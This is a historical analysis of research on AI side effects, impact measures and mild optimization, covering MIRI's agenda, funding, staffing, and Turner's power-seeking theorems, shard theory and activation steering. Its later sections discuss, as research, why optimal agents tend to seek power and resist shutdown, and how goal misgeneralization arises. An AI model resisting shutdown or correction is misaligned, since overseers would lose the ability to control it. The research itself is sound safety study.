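MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) graded the year's work on error tolerance, the category that included impact measures and mild optimization, as "limited". Soares had predicted "modest". The review cited a post on flaws in one way of making an agent indifferent to its own shutdown, and discussions of Hadfield-Menell's proposal for agents that accept correction. Neither is an impact measure or a method of mild optimization. MIRI explained that the research was still very preliminary and that the team had spent too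 much of the year writing up results and proposals.

Taylor was officially in charge of the agenda but, by Taylor's own account, had mostly worked on other things. Around September 2016, Taylor worked on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved yet. In November and December, Taylor studied why Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disagreed. Taylor thought this had mostly been the right choice, because the other work seemed likely to be more valuable. Taylor had largely turned to other work within weeks of the August plan, well before leaving MIRI.

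### The low forecast

In April 2017, MIRI published forecasts for each research area on a scale from 1 ("limited" progress) to 5 ("sizable"). MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* classed most of the 2016 agenda under two of these areas, value specification and error tolerance. Value specification means making it easier to write down the goal people intend. Error tolerance means building systems that avoid large side effects even when the written goal is somewhat wrong. Both areas got a forecast of 1. In the table, the columns for 2015 and 2016 show the forecast, then the result.

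| Research area | 2015 | 2016 | Forecast for 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 3, then 5 | 5, then 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3, then 3 | 3, then 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3, then 3 | 1, then 4 | 1 |
| Error tolerance | 3, then 1 | 3, then 1 | 1 |
| Value specification | 1, then 1 | 3, then 2 | 1 |

Soares recorded the 2017 forecasts on 21 March. He combined the hours MIRI would put into an area with how easy he expected progress to be, so a score of 1 could mean that a problem looked very hard or that hardly anyone would be working on it. The forecasts covered only public results, in a year when MIRI planned to do more of its research in private.

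The other rows help a little in interpreting the low forecast for error tolerance. Vingean reflection is the problem of how an agent can reason about and trust agents smarter than itself. MIRI had planned to give it less attention in 2016 because it assumed progress would need better tools. Logical induction turned out to be such a tool, and progress in the area was rated 4. Soares then forecast another 1 for it, so he evidently didn't use low numbers only for problems he thought were hopeless. He had forecast a 3 for error tolerance two years running, and the result was a 1 both times, so the new forecast may simply have been a correction for past optimism.

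Strategy doesn't explain the low numbers well either. Taylor and colleagues had designed the agenda for a future in which advanced AI arrives fairly soon and resembles present-day machine learning. By April 2017, MIRI's senior staff expected advanced AI sooner than they had before, and they thought this made it more likely to resemble current systems. By that reasoning, the agenda had become more relevant. Yet Taylor was by then working with Sam Eisenstat and Scott Garrabrant on a different question, how some methods of inductive reasoning could give rise to misaligned "subagents". The remaining explanations are that the work was going badly or that the people who could do it preferred something else, and both applied to Taylor.

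MIRI never published a grade for these two forecasts because it reorganised its categories before publishing the year's results. It moved most of the 2016 agenda into a new category, robust delegation, which is about handing a task to another agent without losing control of the outcome. MIRI gave that category a 4 for 2017, against a forecast of 1. The higher grade does not show a recovery, because the category's results for 2015 and 2016 are those of Vingean reflection, and the 2017 work listed under it included progress on self-trust and on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once someone optimizes for it. Goodhart's law is part of the case for mild optimization, but none of the listed results was a new method for mild optimization.

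### Why three of the authors left

MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter*, dated 25 July, announced that LaVictoire and Taylor had left. Critch moved to CHAI the same year, apparently with some overlap, since Critch's title slide for *Superintelligence alignment as the world's top research priority* listed both employers. Yudkowsky was the only one of the agenda's four authors still at MIRI, and Garrabrant, who worked on agent foundations, was the only one left of the four researchers MIRI had hired in 2015.

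Taylor's reasons for dropping the agenda are the best documented. Mainly, the problems were very hard. The team had picked them because they seemed important and might be solvable, but had no strong sense of how to solve them. Agent foundations researchers did have that sense about logical uncertainty, and they got results. Taylor also preferred theory to experiment, and found that these problems did not suit purely theoretical work because nobody could say precisely what would count as a solution.

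This is a verdict in the sense used here, and Taylor was the person best placed to give one, though Taylor gave it only after stopping work on the agenda. But it covered all eight problems together. The specific examples were ambiguity identification and the difficulty of giving a system goals about the outside world. Taylor did not describe a failed attempt at an impact measure or at improving the quantilizer. Impact measures and mild optimization seem to have been dropped along with the rest of the agenda.

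The verdict also depended on what MIRI was trying to achieve. Taylor and colleagues wanted methods that would work for systems far more capable than any that existed, with guarantees that, after some period, a system would make "zero significant mistakes". A penalty that works in a gridworld falls far short of that standard. The problems could well be intractable for an organisation that wanted theorems, even while other people made progress on them by experiment. DeepMind published the first version of relative reachability in June 2018, less than a year after Taylor left.

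Taylor had wider disagreements with MIRI. In a discussion under *Experimental Two-Axis Voting*, Taylor recalled being a "dissident" during 2017 who tried to share criticisms and gather people into a splinter group. Taylor also thought that MIRI's output had become worse after that year. Other participants disputed parts of Taylor's wider account. None of this was about side effects, so even Taylor may have had quite different reasons for leaving the topic and for leaving MIRI.

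MIRI gave no reason for LaVictoire's or Critch's departure beyond saying that the agenda's researchers had moved on to other projects "on good terms". Critch co-wrote the agenda and was one of the five people named to work on it. But his slides list his specialities as bounded rationality and open-source game theory, the study of programs that can read each other's code, so he may never have been likely to spend years on impact measures.

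### MIRI's two explanations

MIRI explained the change differently at different times. In July 2017 it said that its priorities had "shifted somewhat", and that this reflected the departure of LaVictoire and Taylor and the arrival of four new researchers. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018), published sixteen months later, attributed the reduced focus to the problems themselves. MIRI still considered them highly important and said that it kept returning to them, but had found them "less obviously tractable" than its other agendas. The review mentioned the departures only in the section on finances, as the largest reason spending differed from the plan.

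MIRI's finances don't settle which explanation is right. In April 2017, it planned to spend between $2.1 million and $2.5 million that year, with $2.25 million as its best guess. By December it expected to spend about $1.9 million, explaining that higher turnover among researchers had left it with fewer net additions than it had budgeted for. It ended up spending just under $2.1 million. MIRI was not in crisis, since this was about $150,000 below its best guess and it had also underspent by $100,000 in 2016.

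Taylor had largely turned to other work by the autumn of 2016, Soares recorded the low forecast in March 2017, and the departures became public in July. The departures therefore can't be what first stalled the agenda, but they may have decided whether it would recover. As late as March 2017, MIRI thought it "remains to be seen" how tractable the problems were, which left room for another attempt, although most of the people who might have made one had left by the summer.

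### The missing successors

MIRI could have afforded replacements. It raised $5.8 million in 2017, nearly three times what it spent. In December it announced that it aimed to hire around ten more research staff over two years, most of them software engineers for a new set of projects.

According to MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018), those projects grew out of ideas from Soares, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein, who had begun a forerunner of the work about three years earlier. That was before the 2016 agenda existed, so MIRI did not invent the new directions as a substitute after losing Taylor. The projects sought new foundations for a kind of optimization whose inner workings people could understand, as an alternative to the methods behind modern machine learning.

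MIRI's new work was also easier to staff. The organisation had previously known how to speed up its research only with a rare kind of mathematician, but it now believed that good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute. This gave managers a reason, unrelated to the merits of impact measures, to expand the new work.

The researchers who arrived in 2017 did not fill the gap either. In its August 2016 plan, MIRI had already assigned two of the four named in the newsletter, Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, to logical uncertainty and decision theory. MIRI also held fewer workshops on the agenda. It held three in 2016, while its three research workshops in 2017 covered this agenda, agent foundations and Christiano's research.

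Funders had little reason to push MIRI away from agent foundations. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records a $3.75 million grant in October 2017. Open Philanthropy increased its support largely because an outside machine learning researcher had praised logical induction, which came from the agent foundations half of MIRI's work.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* had seemed to announce a turn by MIRI towards mainstream machine learning. An outside review, *2018 AI safety literature review and charity*, judged from MIRI's publications that the shift was smaller than expected and that most of the work was still on agent foundations.

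The topic still appeared in MIRI's 2018 writing. *Embedded Agency*, which compares the quantilizer to a knob, was MIRI's biggest agent foundations publication of that year, according to MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019). In an appeal to engineers that year, MIRI asked, as an example of a question they might help answer, whether there is a watertight way to put an upper limit on how much optimization happens inside an optimizer, which is close to mild optimization. MIRI had by then decided to keep most new results private by default, so its staff may have done more on the question than outsiders can see.

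Abram Demski reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had later also eliminated its agent foundations team in a change of strategy. That research programme had been much more productive than the 2016 agenda, so MIRI's decision to close a programme is weak evidence of what it thought of the individual problems.

### Oxford

At the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), low-impact AI was one of several projects for one researcher. *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (2017) lists what each member of the institute's AI safety group was doing. Armstrong was writing a paper on low-impact AI and "oracles", systems that only answer questions. He was also writing a paper with Jan Leike, an FHI associate who worked at DeepMind, on learning human values, collaborating with DeepMind researchers, and publishing on whether advanced civilisations might be postponing their computing until the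 universe is colder. Eric Drexler was working on adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool a machine learning system, and on a new way of thinking about AI as a set of services. Owain Evans led a team working on using human intervention to help learning agents avoid catastrophes.

Because Armstrong was also in MIRI's August 2016 plan, anyone who adds up the staff of the two organisations will count him twice.

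The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was growing in 2017 and had enough money to last until early 2020. It wanted interns with a machine learning background for AI safety, and three had just joined to help Evans. Around the end of the year, it was advertising an internship in AI safety and reinforcement learning. FHI did not advertise a post on low impact, though an intern could perhaps have chosen to work with Armstrong.

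### London and Berkeley

DeepMind did not publish staffing reviews like MIRI's, so its staffing has to be inferred from author lists. Krakovna, the first author of both papers, had joined by 2016 and is the only person there who seems to have made side effects a main line of work. The other repeat authors may have contributed anything from a few days of advice to months of coding. The only change in the author list between the two papers was that Ngo replaced Kumar. Kumar still helped with the second paper, so the change does not show that DeepMind was hiring for the topic.

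Interest at Berkeley was briefer, and nobody there seems to have worked mainly on side effects for long. The Berkeley group led only one of the eight papers. That paper's first author, Shah, was still a doctoral student at CHAI in August 2019, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*.

The closest thing to a vacancy in the area was a Berkeley postdoc on a neighbouring problem, corrigibility, which is the design of agents that let people correct them or switch them off. MIRI and Stuart Russell won a $75,000 grant for the post and had supervisors ready, but they couldn't fill it in time. The project never started for that reason, not because anyone had judged the topic unpromising. Russell later founded CHAI with a much larger grant, which covered corrigibility along with other safety problems.

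### The closure of FHI

Work on side effects had already faded when FHI closed in 2024, so the closure does not explain the decline. The latest of Armstrong's posts on low impact mentioned above dates from 2020, and FHI had no team on the subject. But the closure removed an employer that had let Armstrong spend years on this problem and several others, an arrangement that suits a topic too small to have its own jobs.

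## How much money and how many people it had

The three known grants for work on side effects, impact measures or mild optimization total $70,000. All three came between 2019 and 2021 from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that mostly supports individuals and small projects, many of them concerned with risks from AI. Two went to Turner, the lead author on AUP. Employers such as DeepMind and MIRI almost certainly spent more on the topic, but the money went to the salaries of people who also worked on other things.

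### The grants that named the topic

Turner applied for the first grant in early 2019, while in the third year of a computer science doctorate and working as a teaching assistant to pay for it. Turner asked for one or more terms of funding, to leave more time for research. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $30,000 for work towards a thesis on "mild optimization and corrigibility", according to its report on that round, *April 2019* (2019). This was about 3.4% of the $875,150 that the fund divided among 21 recipients.

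Turner had designed AUP the summer before, so the central idea predated all the grants. The application also included plans to study the parts of MIRI's machine learning agenda on corrigibility and mild optimization. MIRI no longer had the staff for these problems, and a student elsewhere was now taking them up.

Turner received a second $30,000 grant in January 2020. It covered living expenses and tuition while Turner studied when and why AI designs seek power over their surroundings, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* (2020). Power-seeking is closely related to AUP, which penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, and the fund treated the grant as a continuation of Turner's existing research. But the $70,000 total excludes this grant because its stated purpose doesn't mention side effects. Including it would bring the total to $100,000.

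The third grant to Turner was also for $30,000, and its purpose was "Formalizing the side effect avoidance problem". It was separate from the power-seeking grant. One database of the fund's grants puts the side effects grant in early 2020, which makes the two look like the same grant, but that date is most likely wrong. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) gives a payout date of April 2021 for its round and lists the 2019 and 2020 awards as earlier grants to Turner. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, also list the power-seeking grant under 2020 and the side effects grant under 2021.

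The only other known recipient is Vincent Luczkow, who got $10,000 for "Counterfactual impact minimization", according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020). The fund later mentioned Luczkow as one of several graduate students whose income it had supplemented. This kind of grant buys less research than the amount suggests. In the fund's 2021 report, Adam Gleave, one of its managers, estimated that an extra $20,000 a year might give a student two to eight more productive hours a week, at a cost of $50 to $200 an hour. At those prices, $10,000 buys 50 to 200 hours, or about one to five working weeks. Gleave was writing about a different student, who planned to spend the money on things like office equipment and a cleaning service, so the estimate is only a rough guide to what Luczkow's grant achieved.

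The table lists these grants alongside the fund's later support for Turner.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose | In the $70,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2019 | Turner | $30,000 | Thesis on mild optimization and corrigibility | Yes |
| January 2020 | Turner | $30,000 | When and why AI designs seek power | No |
| Spring 2020 | Luczkow | $10,000 | Counterfactual impact minimization | Yes |
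| Spring 2021 | Turner | $30,000 | Formalizing side effect avoidance | Yes |
| 2022 | Turner | $31,500 | Supplement to a research fellowship at CHAI | No |
| 2023 | Turner and team | $115,411 | Steering vectors | No |
| January 2023 | Turner | $220,000 | Shard theory and interpretability | No |

### Why the later grants were larger

The two 2023 awards come to $335,411, nearly five times the total for side effects and mild optimization. The larger award was a stipend for a year of research on shard theory and interpretability. Shard theory is the view that trained agents have many motivations, each triggered by different situations, rather than a single fixed goal, and interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained models. The smaller award paid for work on activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activations while it runs.

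It would be easy to conclude that the fund preferred the new topics and paid Turner to switch. But much of the difference comes from who was being paid and for how long. In 2019 and 2020 the fund was supporting a doctoral student. By 2023 Turner had a PhD and could have earned far more in industry, which the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Alexander Turner* gives as one reason for a stipend "on the higher side". (The same grantmaking team made the award, and one paper had already come out of it when that page was written.)

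Oliver Habryka, the manager who evaluated the stipend, explained in the report by Bergal and colleagues that he usually started at 30% below industry pay. He thought self-employed people should get 20–40% more to cover costs such as health insurance. If Habryka applied both rules literally, the stipend was 84–98% of industry pay, so $220,000 corresponds to a salary of roughly $225,000 to $262,000. The calculation didn't depend on the research topic. The steering grant was also less generous than it looks, because it covered five people, including travel and office space, at about $23,000 each, which is less than Turner's first grant.

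Habryka's reasons for funding Turner also stayed much the same as the topic changed. Habryka doubted from the start that impact measures would lead to much progress, and in 2019 relied on other researchers who were more enthusiastic. Habryka was not very excited about power-seeking or shard theory either, but supported the 2023 stipend because Turner did high-quality work and had produced more insight than Habryka expected from directions that had looked fruitless. Habryka thought such work especially worth rewarding because it showed that the sceptics were at least partly wrong.

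Activation steering was a partial exception. Habryka called it an "obvious thing to try that could maybe help" and wanted many more people to do it. So the fund mildly preferred one of Turner's new subjects, but it had not refused to fund the old one, side effects. In spring 2021, more than three years after MIRI's team broke up, it gave Turner the full $30,000 for that work after only a light review, because Habryka had already evaluated two similar applications in detail.

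Other managers at the fund reasoned similarly. Evan Hubinger, a guest manager who evaluated some of the 2021 grants, argued for giving researchers with a good record "a sort of tenure", so that they could work on whatever excited them most. This policy let researchers continue with an unpopular topic for as long as they wanted. They could also change subject without losing income, so the policy did nothing to keep a topic going once its researchers lost interest.

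### What the total leaves out

The $70,000 is a minimum because it covers only one fund. Any money for this topic from other sources, such as the Future of Life Institute or university research grants, would raise the total. The fund's own lists also include borderline cases. In 2021 it gave David Reber $3,273 to extend a design for a "pessimistic" reinforcement learning agent, which behaves conservatively when it is uncertain. This is similar in spirit to mild optimization, though the grant description mentions neither mild optimization nor impact measures. Hubinger suspected that the design's guarantees would not hold with deep learning, but he thought the theory had some value and the project would be good training for Reber.

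Larger sums went to organisations where someone might have worked on side effects. None of these can go into the total, because recipients were free to use the money or the staff on other subjects:

- MIRI received $50,000 in the 2019 round with no restrictions on its use.
- CHAI received $75,000 in 2020 and $48,000 in 2021 to hire engineers who would help its researchers with experiments. The second of these grants went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university research groups.
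- AI Safety Camp, a programme where newcomers try out AI safety research, received $25,000 in 2019 and $85,000 in 2021. Reber planned to do the pessimistic-agent project there, which shows how money for a general programme can reach a neighbouring topic without appearing under its name.

Salaries are a much bigger gap. If MIRI had followed its 2016 plan and divided the agenda's half of its research time evenly among its topics, impact measures and mild optimization would have taken an eighth of its research time. MIRI spent just under $2.1 million in total in 2017, and an eighth of that is about $260,000. This is far too high an estimate of what MIRI spent on them, because total spending includes much besides research and Taylor had already turned to other work. The true amount could be anywhere from almost nothing to a few times the value of all the earmarked grants.

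DeepMind's spending is even harder to estimate. Even half of Krakovna's pay between mid-2018 and late 2020 would probably come to more than $70,000, but she had other duties, and there is no basis for even a rough guess for the other authors.

The other papers also relied mainly on general funding, such as salaries at the Partnership on AI and at universities. Even Turner, the one researcher with several grants, depended on the teaching assistantship for his first year on AUP, so the earmarked money covered only part of the cost of his work.

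### How many people worked on it

Seventeen of the twenty authors published one of the main papers between 2018 and 2020. Most of them also had other work, so full-time equivalents (FTEs) are a better measure than a count of names. One FTE is the work of one person employed full time, so two people who each spend half their time on a topic count as one.

Nobody recorded the authors' hours, so the time shares here are invented to give an idea of the scale. If Krakovna, Turner and Wainwright spent all their working time on side effects in 2019, and the other fourteen spent a tenth of theirs, the total would be 4.4 full-time equivalents. If the fourteen spent a fifth, it would be 5.8. The effort was therefore probably about the size of one small research team, spread over several employers on two continents.

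There are published estimates for 2025. A survey of technical AI safety covering the year to 30 November 2025 has an entry for mild optimization, but none for impact measures or side effects. The closest other entry, on the safety of reinforcement learning, covers reward learning, agents that learn the wrong goal, and agents that exploit flaws in their instructions. Any new paper on impact measures would either appear under one of these entries or be missing from the survey.

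The table compares mild optimization with some other entries. Activation engineering is another name for activation steering, and a capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous. The last column shows the number of papers divided by the high and low estimates of staff.

| Topic | Papers | FTEs | Papers per FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild optimization | 4 | 10–50 | 0.08–0.4 |
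| Safety of reinforcement learning | 11 | 20–70 | 0.16–0.55 |
| Activation engineering | 15 | 20–100 | 0.15–0.75 |
| Capability evaluations | 34 | over 100 | under 0.34 |
| Corrigibility, miscellaneous | 9 | 1–10 | 0.9–9 |

Mild optimization had about a quarter as many papers as activation engineering and an eighth as many as capability evaluations. The gap in estimated staff is smaller, but the upper estimates are hard to believe. If fifty people had worked on mild optimization full time, they would have produced one listed paper per 12.5 person-years. The miscellaneous corrigibility entry has more than twice as many papers, with an estimated staff of at most ten. Companies may employ people on mild optimization who publish little, and the survey lists Google DeepMind as the funder, but it names no researchers under the entry. Ten people seems more plausible than fifty, and the real number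 may be lower.

The survey's compilers said they spent about two hours on each entry, were not specialists in most of the subjects, and used only public information. They let the same person appear under several topics, so adding up the entries would count some people more than once. The paper counts are also partial, because the survey includes only about 700 of the more than 2,000 links they collected. The consultancy AE Studio complained that its entry listed work under titles that did not exist, and mistakes of this kind could easily change a count as small as four.

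The survey also defines mild optimization broadly, as getting AI to "satisfice", or accept a good enough result, so that it does not over-optimize a flawed measure. That covers quantilizers, but it could also include a lot of work by people who had never read Taylor's paper and would not say they work on mild optimization. An estimate of ten or more FTEs in 2025 therefore doesn't show that the small field of 2019 had doubled. Meanwhile, *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* came from a team inside the field that took up the subject partly because it thought too few researchers were working on it.

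Even if the survey's figures are right, mild optimization had become a very small part of AI safety. The survey had roughly 800 links, of which four were papers on mild optimization and more than forty were papers on sparse coding, a technique for finding the concepts inside a neural network. The number of people working on mild optimization may have grown since 2019 while the rest of the field grew much faster.

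### Whether money was the obstacle

The shortage of money seems to have come after the early work ended, so it probably wasn't the cause. In the 2019 round the Long-Term Future Fund received an unexpected donation of about $715,000 and reopened applications for two weeks to find more projects. Habryka wrote at the time that groups working on existential risk had been short of money for many years, which had kept salaries low, but that things had improved a lot.

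The fund spent $1.4 million in 2020 and expected to be able to spend between $3 million and $8 million in 2021, though it was still raising part of that. Hubinger did not think AI safety was very short of money and expected that good projects could usually find funding. He was writing about AI safety in general, not side effects in particular, but Turner's third grant in the same round fits his view.

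The fund's finances worsened at the end of 2022, when less money was available for this kind of work overall. Bergal and colleagues write that the fund raised its standards enough that it would have rejected 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. By July 2023 it had about $1 million in reserve, roughly what it had been spending each month, and had put on hold the weakest 40% or so of the applications it still wanted to fund. Meanwhile, applications had risen from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in 2023.

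All this happened at least two years after the last of the eight main papers, so it can't have caused the decline that was already visible, but it could have made a revival harder. Between January 2022 and April 2023, the fund still approved 37.4% of all applications, and half of those that passed its first look. A competent proposal on impact measures would have had a reasonable chance, especially as the fund had funded work on the subject before. The fund has since closed and a Transformative AI Fund has replaced it, according to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*, so the only known source of grants for the topic no longer exists in its old form.

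Some signs suggest that people were scarcer than money. The Berkeley postdoc on corrigibility had a grant and willing supervisors but nobody to take the job in time. Only one of the 21 grants in the 2019 round and one of the 27 in the 2021 report mentioned side effects or mild optimization, and both went to the same person. But lists of successful applicants can't show whether few others applied or the fund rejected those who did.

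The job market may have discouraged newcomers too. Gleave wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's 2021 report that research directions tend to be "sticky", because teams usually hire people who have already done similar work. In most subjects this keeps researchers where they are, but side effects had no dedicated team anywhere by 2021, so a student who wrote a thesis on them would probably have had to change subject to get a job. Even a generous grant would not have solved that problem, since grants last only a year or so.

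In 2026 the Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on the related problem of keeping AI systems open to correction, received more than 100 applications requesting a total of about $2.5 million. It awarded $132,000 to eight applicants, an average of $16,500 each. It funded fewer than 8% of the applications and granted about 5% of the money requested. The fund was far more selective than the Long-Term Future Fund had been in 2022 and 2023, and its awards were smaller than any of Turner's.

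By 2026, at least a hundred people or teams were willing to apply for money to work on a problem that Taylor and Turner had both studied alongside mild optimization. It is less clear that money was short. The fund may have turned away good projects for lack of cash if it had only $132,000 to give. If it had more and held some back, it was short of applications it thought worth funding. Writing an application also takes less work than doing a year of research, and some applicants probably had other offers or would have worked on the subject anyway.

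The figures are even less informative about 2019 to 2021, when AI safety was a much smaller field and a similar call for proposals might have drawn ten applications instead of a hundred. No funder seems to have issued one for impact measures, so nobody knows how many researchers would have applied.

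## Where the researchers went

Nearly everyone who wrote about impact measures or mild optimization moved to another subject within a few years, and most also changed employers. The table covers fourteen of the twenty authors counted earlier, plus LaVictoire and Critch, who co-wrote MIRI's 2016 agenda. The last column shows whether each person's employer, topic or both changed after their last work on side effects or mild optimization.

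| Researcher | Last work on the topic | Later employer | Later subject | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner | Paper in 2020, research until 2022, Oregon State | CHAI, then Google DeepMind from 2023 to 2026 | Power-seeking, shard theory, activation steering | Both |
| Krakovna | 2020, DeepMind | Same | Power-seeking, capability evaluations | Topic |
| Orseau | 2020, DeepMind | Same | Search algorithms | Topic |
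| Kumar | 2019, DeepMind | Same in 2024 | Capability evaluations | Topic |
| Martic | 2020, DeepMind | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Shah | 2019, UC Berkeley | DeepMind | Leads AGI safety | Both |
| Hadfield-Menell | 2019, UC Berkeley | MIT | AI alignment in general | Both |
| Tadepalli | 2020, Oregon State | Same | Power-seeking | Topic |
| Ratzlaff | 2020, Oregon State | Intel Labs | Models that handle images and text | Both |
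| Armstrong | 2020, FHI | Aligned AI | Carrying concepts over to new situations | Both |
| Levinstein | 2017, FHI | University of Illinois, possibly Anthropic | Whether language models have beliefs | Both |
| Taylor | 2016, MIRI | Median Group | Forecasting, philosophy | Both |
| Critch | 2016, MIRI | CHAI, Encultured AI | Interactions among many AI systems | Both |
| LaVictoire | 2016, MIRI | Unclear | Unclear | Employer, perhaps topic |
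| Wainwright | 2019, Partnership on AI | OpenAI | Training on human feedback | Both |
| Eckersley | 2019, Partnership on AI | AI Objectives Institute | AI and social institutions | Both |

### Turner and the power-seeking theorems

Turner began a doctorate in 2016 and switched to AI safety in early 2018, so he had to find a new adviser who would allow it. He worked on low impact from spring 2018 to June 2022, well after his last paper on it. From autumn 2019 he also worked on proving that most goals give an agent a reason to seek power.

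The informal argument was already familiar. An agent that someone has switched off can achieve almost nothing, so an agent with almost any goal has a reason to stay on. Turner wanted a theorem, and for that he needed a definition of power. He defined the power of a state $s$ as the agent's average ability to collect reward from there, over reward functions $R$ drawn at random:

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

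$V^*_R(s)$ is the most reward the agent could collect from $s$ onwards, with each later step counting for $\gamma$ times the one before. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose a robot stands in a corridor with $k$ doors. It will walk through one and stay in that room forever, and each room gives a fixed reward per step, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The best room is worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times its reward. The definition of power multiplies this value by $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, which cancels the first factor, so the robot's power is the average value of the highest of $k$ random numbers, or $k/(k+1)$. Its power is 1/2 with one door, 3/4 with three, and 9/10 with nine.

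Power is close to what AUP measures, except that AUP uses a limited set of auxiliary goals, while power is an average over a whole distribution of goals.

Turner published the main theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), written with Logan Smith and three people mentioned earlier: Shah, Critch and Tadepalli. The argument uses symmetry. Suppose a robot can either accept shutdown or go on to one of three rooms, and it cares only about where it ends up. If a reward function makes shutdown the best of the four outcomes, swapping shutdown's reward with a room's reward gives a function that makes that room best. There are three rooms to swap with, so for every reward function that favours shutdown, three favour staying on.

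A 2022 follow-up extended the result from perfect optimizers to a wide class of other decision rules. This is a problem for mild optimization, because settling for "good enough" does not by itself make an agent accept shutdown. Suppose the robot picks at random among all the outcomes with a reward of at least 0.5, or among all four if none qualifies. This rule treats shutdown the same as the three rooms, so averaged over reward functions, the robot still ends up in a room three times out of four.

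A quantilizer can do better if its trusted distribution strongly favours shutdown. If that distribution gives the three rooms a combined probability of 1%, a 0.1-quantilizer can choose them at most 10% of the time, because it can make an action at most ten times as likely as the distribution does. The safety here comes from the trusted distribution, and optimization removes only a small part of it.

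Turner's dissertation contained 281 theorems, and he remained proud of the mathematics. But by October 2024 he felt conflicted about the papers, because they treat reward as the thing an agent wants. He had come to think that reward is a signal that shapes an agent during training, and that the trained agent does not necessarily want it. If so, the theorems are correct about ideal agents but a poor guide to trained ones. He sometimes imagined retracting the 2021 paper so that it would stop misleading people.

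### Shard theory

That change of view began in early 2022, when Quintin Pope approached Turner with what Pope considered a new way of thinking about alignment. One of Pope's questions was why neuroscientists, who know where the brain's reward circuits are, don't stimulate their own. If people's values lead them to resist a temptation that evolution can hardly have prepared them for, the way those values form might hold lessons for training AI.

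Turner gave the idea about a 5% chance of being a direct and fairly short path to solving alignment. He decided this was enough to justify promoting it, even though he expected to end up looking a little silly. He worked on it from February to December 2022, which overlapped with his last months on impact measures and power-seeking.

Shard theory consists of three claims about a system that has learned from experience. The system's decisions depend on intermediate concepts it has learned, such as whether a friend is present. Training strengthens particular influences on those decisions, called "shards", in situations where those concepts are active. The shards that a situation activates together determine what the system does at that moment.

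Turner gives the example of caring about a friend called Bill. Most of the experiences that taught someone to care about Bill probably happened when Bill was in sight. The theory therefore predicts that the person will be more considerate of Bill when he is there than when a decision affects him from far away. A model of the person as maximizing one fixed goal, in which Bill's welfare always has the same weight, does not predict this.

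Researchers had wanted impact penalties largely because a small error in an agent's goal can be disastrous if the agent relentlessly maximizes it. Shard theory is more hopeful, because an agent with many motivations could be restrained by a concern for people even when some of its other motivations are wrong. Turner and Pope thought a trained AI did not need a perfect mixture of shards, and that stronger good shards would give human welfare more weight. But this depends on the good shards staying influential as the agent becomes more capable, which the theory does not guarantee.

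Turner still thought in 2024 that shard theory was broadly correct, but he wished he had called it a "frame" instead of a theory and set out its claims as separate propositions that critics could attack one by one. It was also harder to say what the shards of a chatbot would be than those of a person or a maze-solving agent. He and Pope never got far into the parts they found most interesting, because explaining the starting ideas took more work than they had expected.

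At the end of 2022, Turner switched to experiments because AI was advancing quickly, he wanted to have a concrete effect, and he was tired of arguing online. Critch had also persuaded him that people would take his ideas more seriously if he first used them to do something nobody else could.

### The maze agent

Turner's first experiments tested shard theory on a small neural network trained to steer a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. He worked with Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer, whom he was supervising through MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers. The network came from earlier research by others on goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the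 cheese and sometimes to the corner.

Shard theory suggested that the network had learned several goals, each active in different situations. Turner's team looked for them in its activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. They found a way to change the mouse's behaviour without any retraining:

1. Run the network on a maze that contains cheese, and record the activations at one layer.
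2. Remove the cheese, run the network on the same maze, and record the same layer again.
3. Subtract the second set of numbers from the first. The maze is otherwise identical, so the difference reflects the presence of the cheese. The team called it the cheese vector.
4. Let the mouse move through a maze as usual, but subtract the cheese vector from that layer at every step.

Suppose the layer had only two activations. With cheese they are (0.9, 0.4) and without it (0.2, 0.4), so the cheese vector is the difference, (0.7, 0). If the activations are (0.8, 0.6) at some later step, subtracting the vector leaves (0.1, 0.6). The activation that responds to cheese is now close to zero, and the other has not changed. A real layer has thousands of activations, and nobody can be sure in advance that a single subtraction will separate one concept from the rest this cleanly.

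In the actual network, it worked well enough to change the mouse's route. In a maze where the mouse had been drawn to both the cheese and the right-hand side, it ignored the cheese and went right. The team also found a vector that sent the mouse to the top right corner when added. In another experiment, they set a single activation halfway through the network to +5.5, and the mouse often went to the corresponding place in the maze.

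These results fit the idea that a network can have several goals that researchers can strengthen or weaken separately. They are weaker evidence for shard theory as an account of advanced AI or of people, because they come from one small network whose training had linked the cheese with the corner. Turner still wrote down a 60% chance that the technique would be a big deal for large language models, after seeing the cheese vector work on only a few mazes.

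### Steering GPT-2-XL

The next test was on GPT-2-XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI had released in 2019. A language model has no cheese to remove, so the team got its vector by comparing two pieces of text. The formula is

$$h' = h + c\,(h_{+} - h_{-})$$

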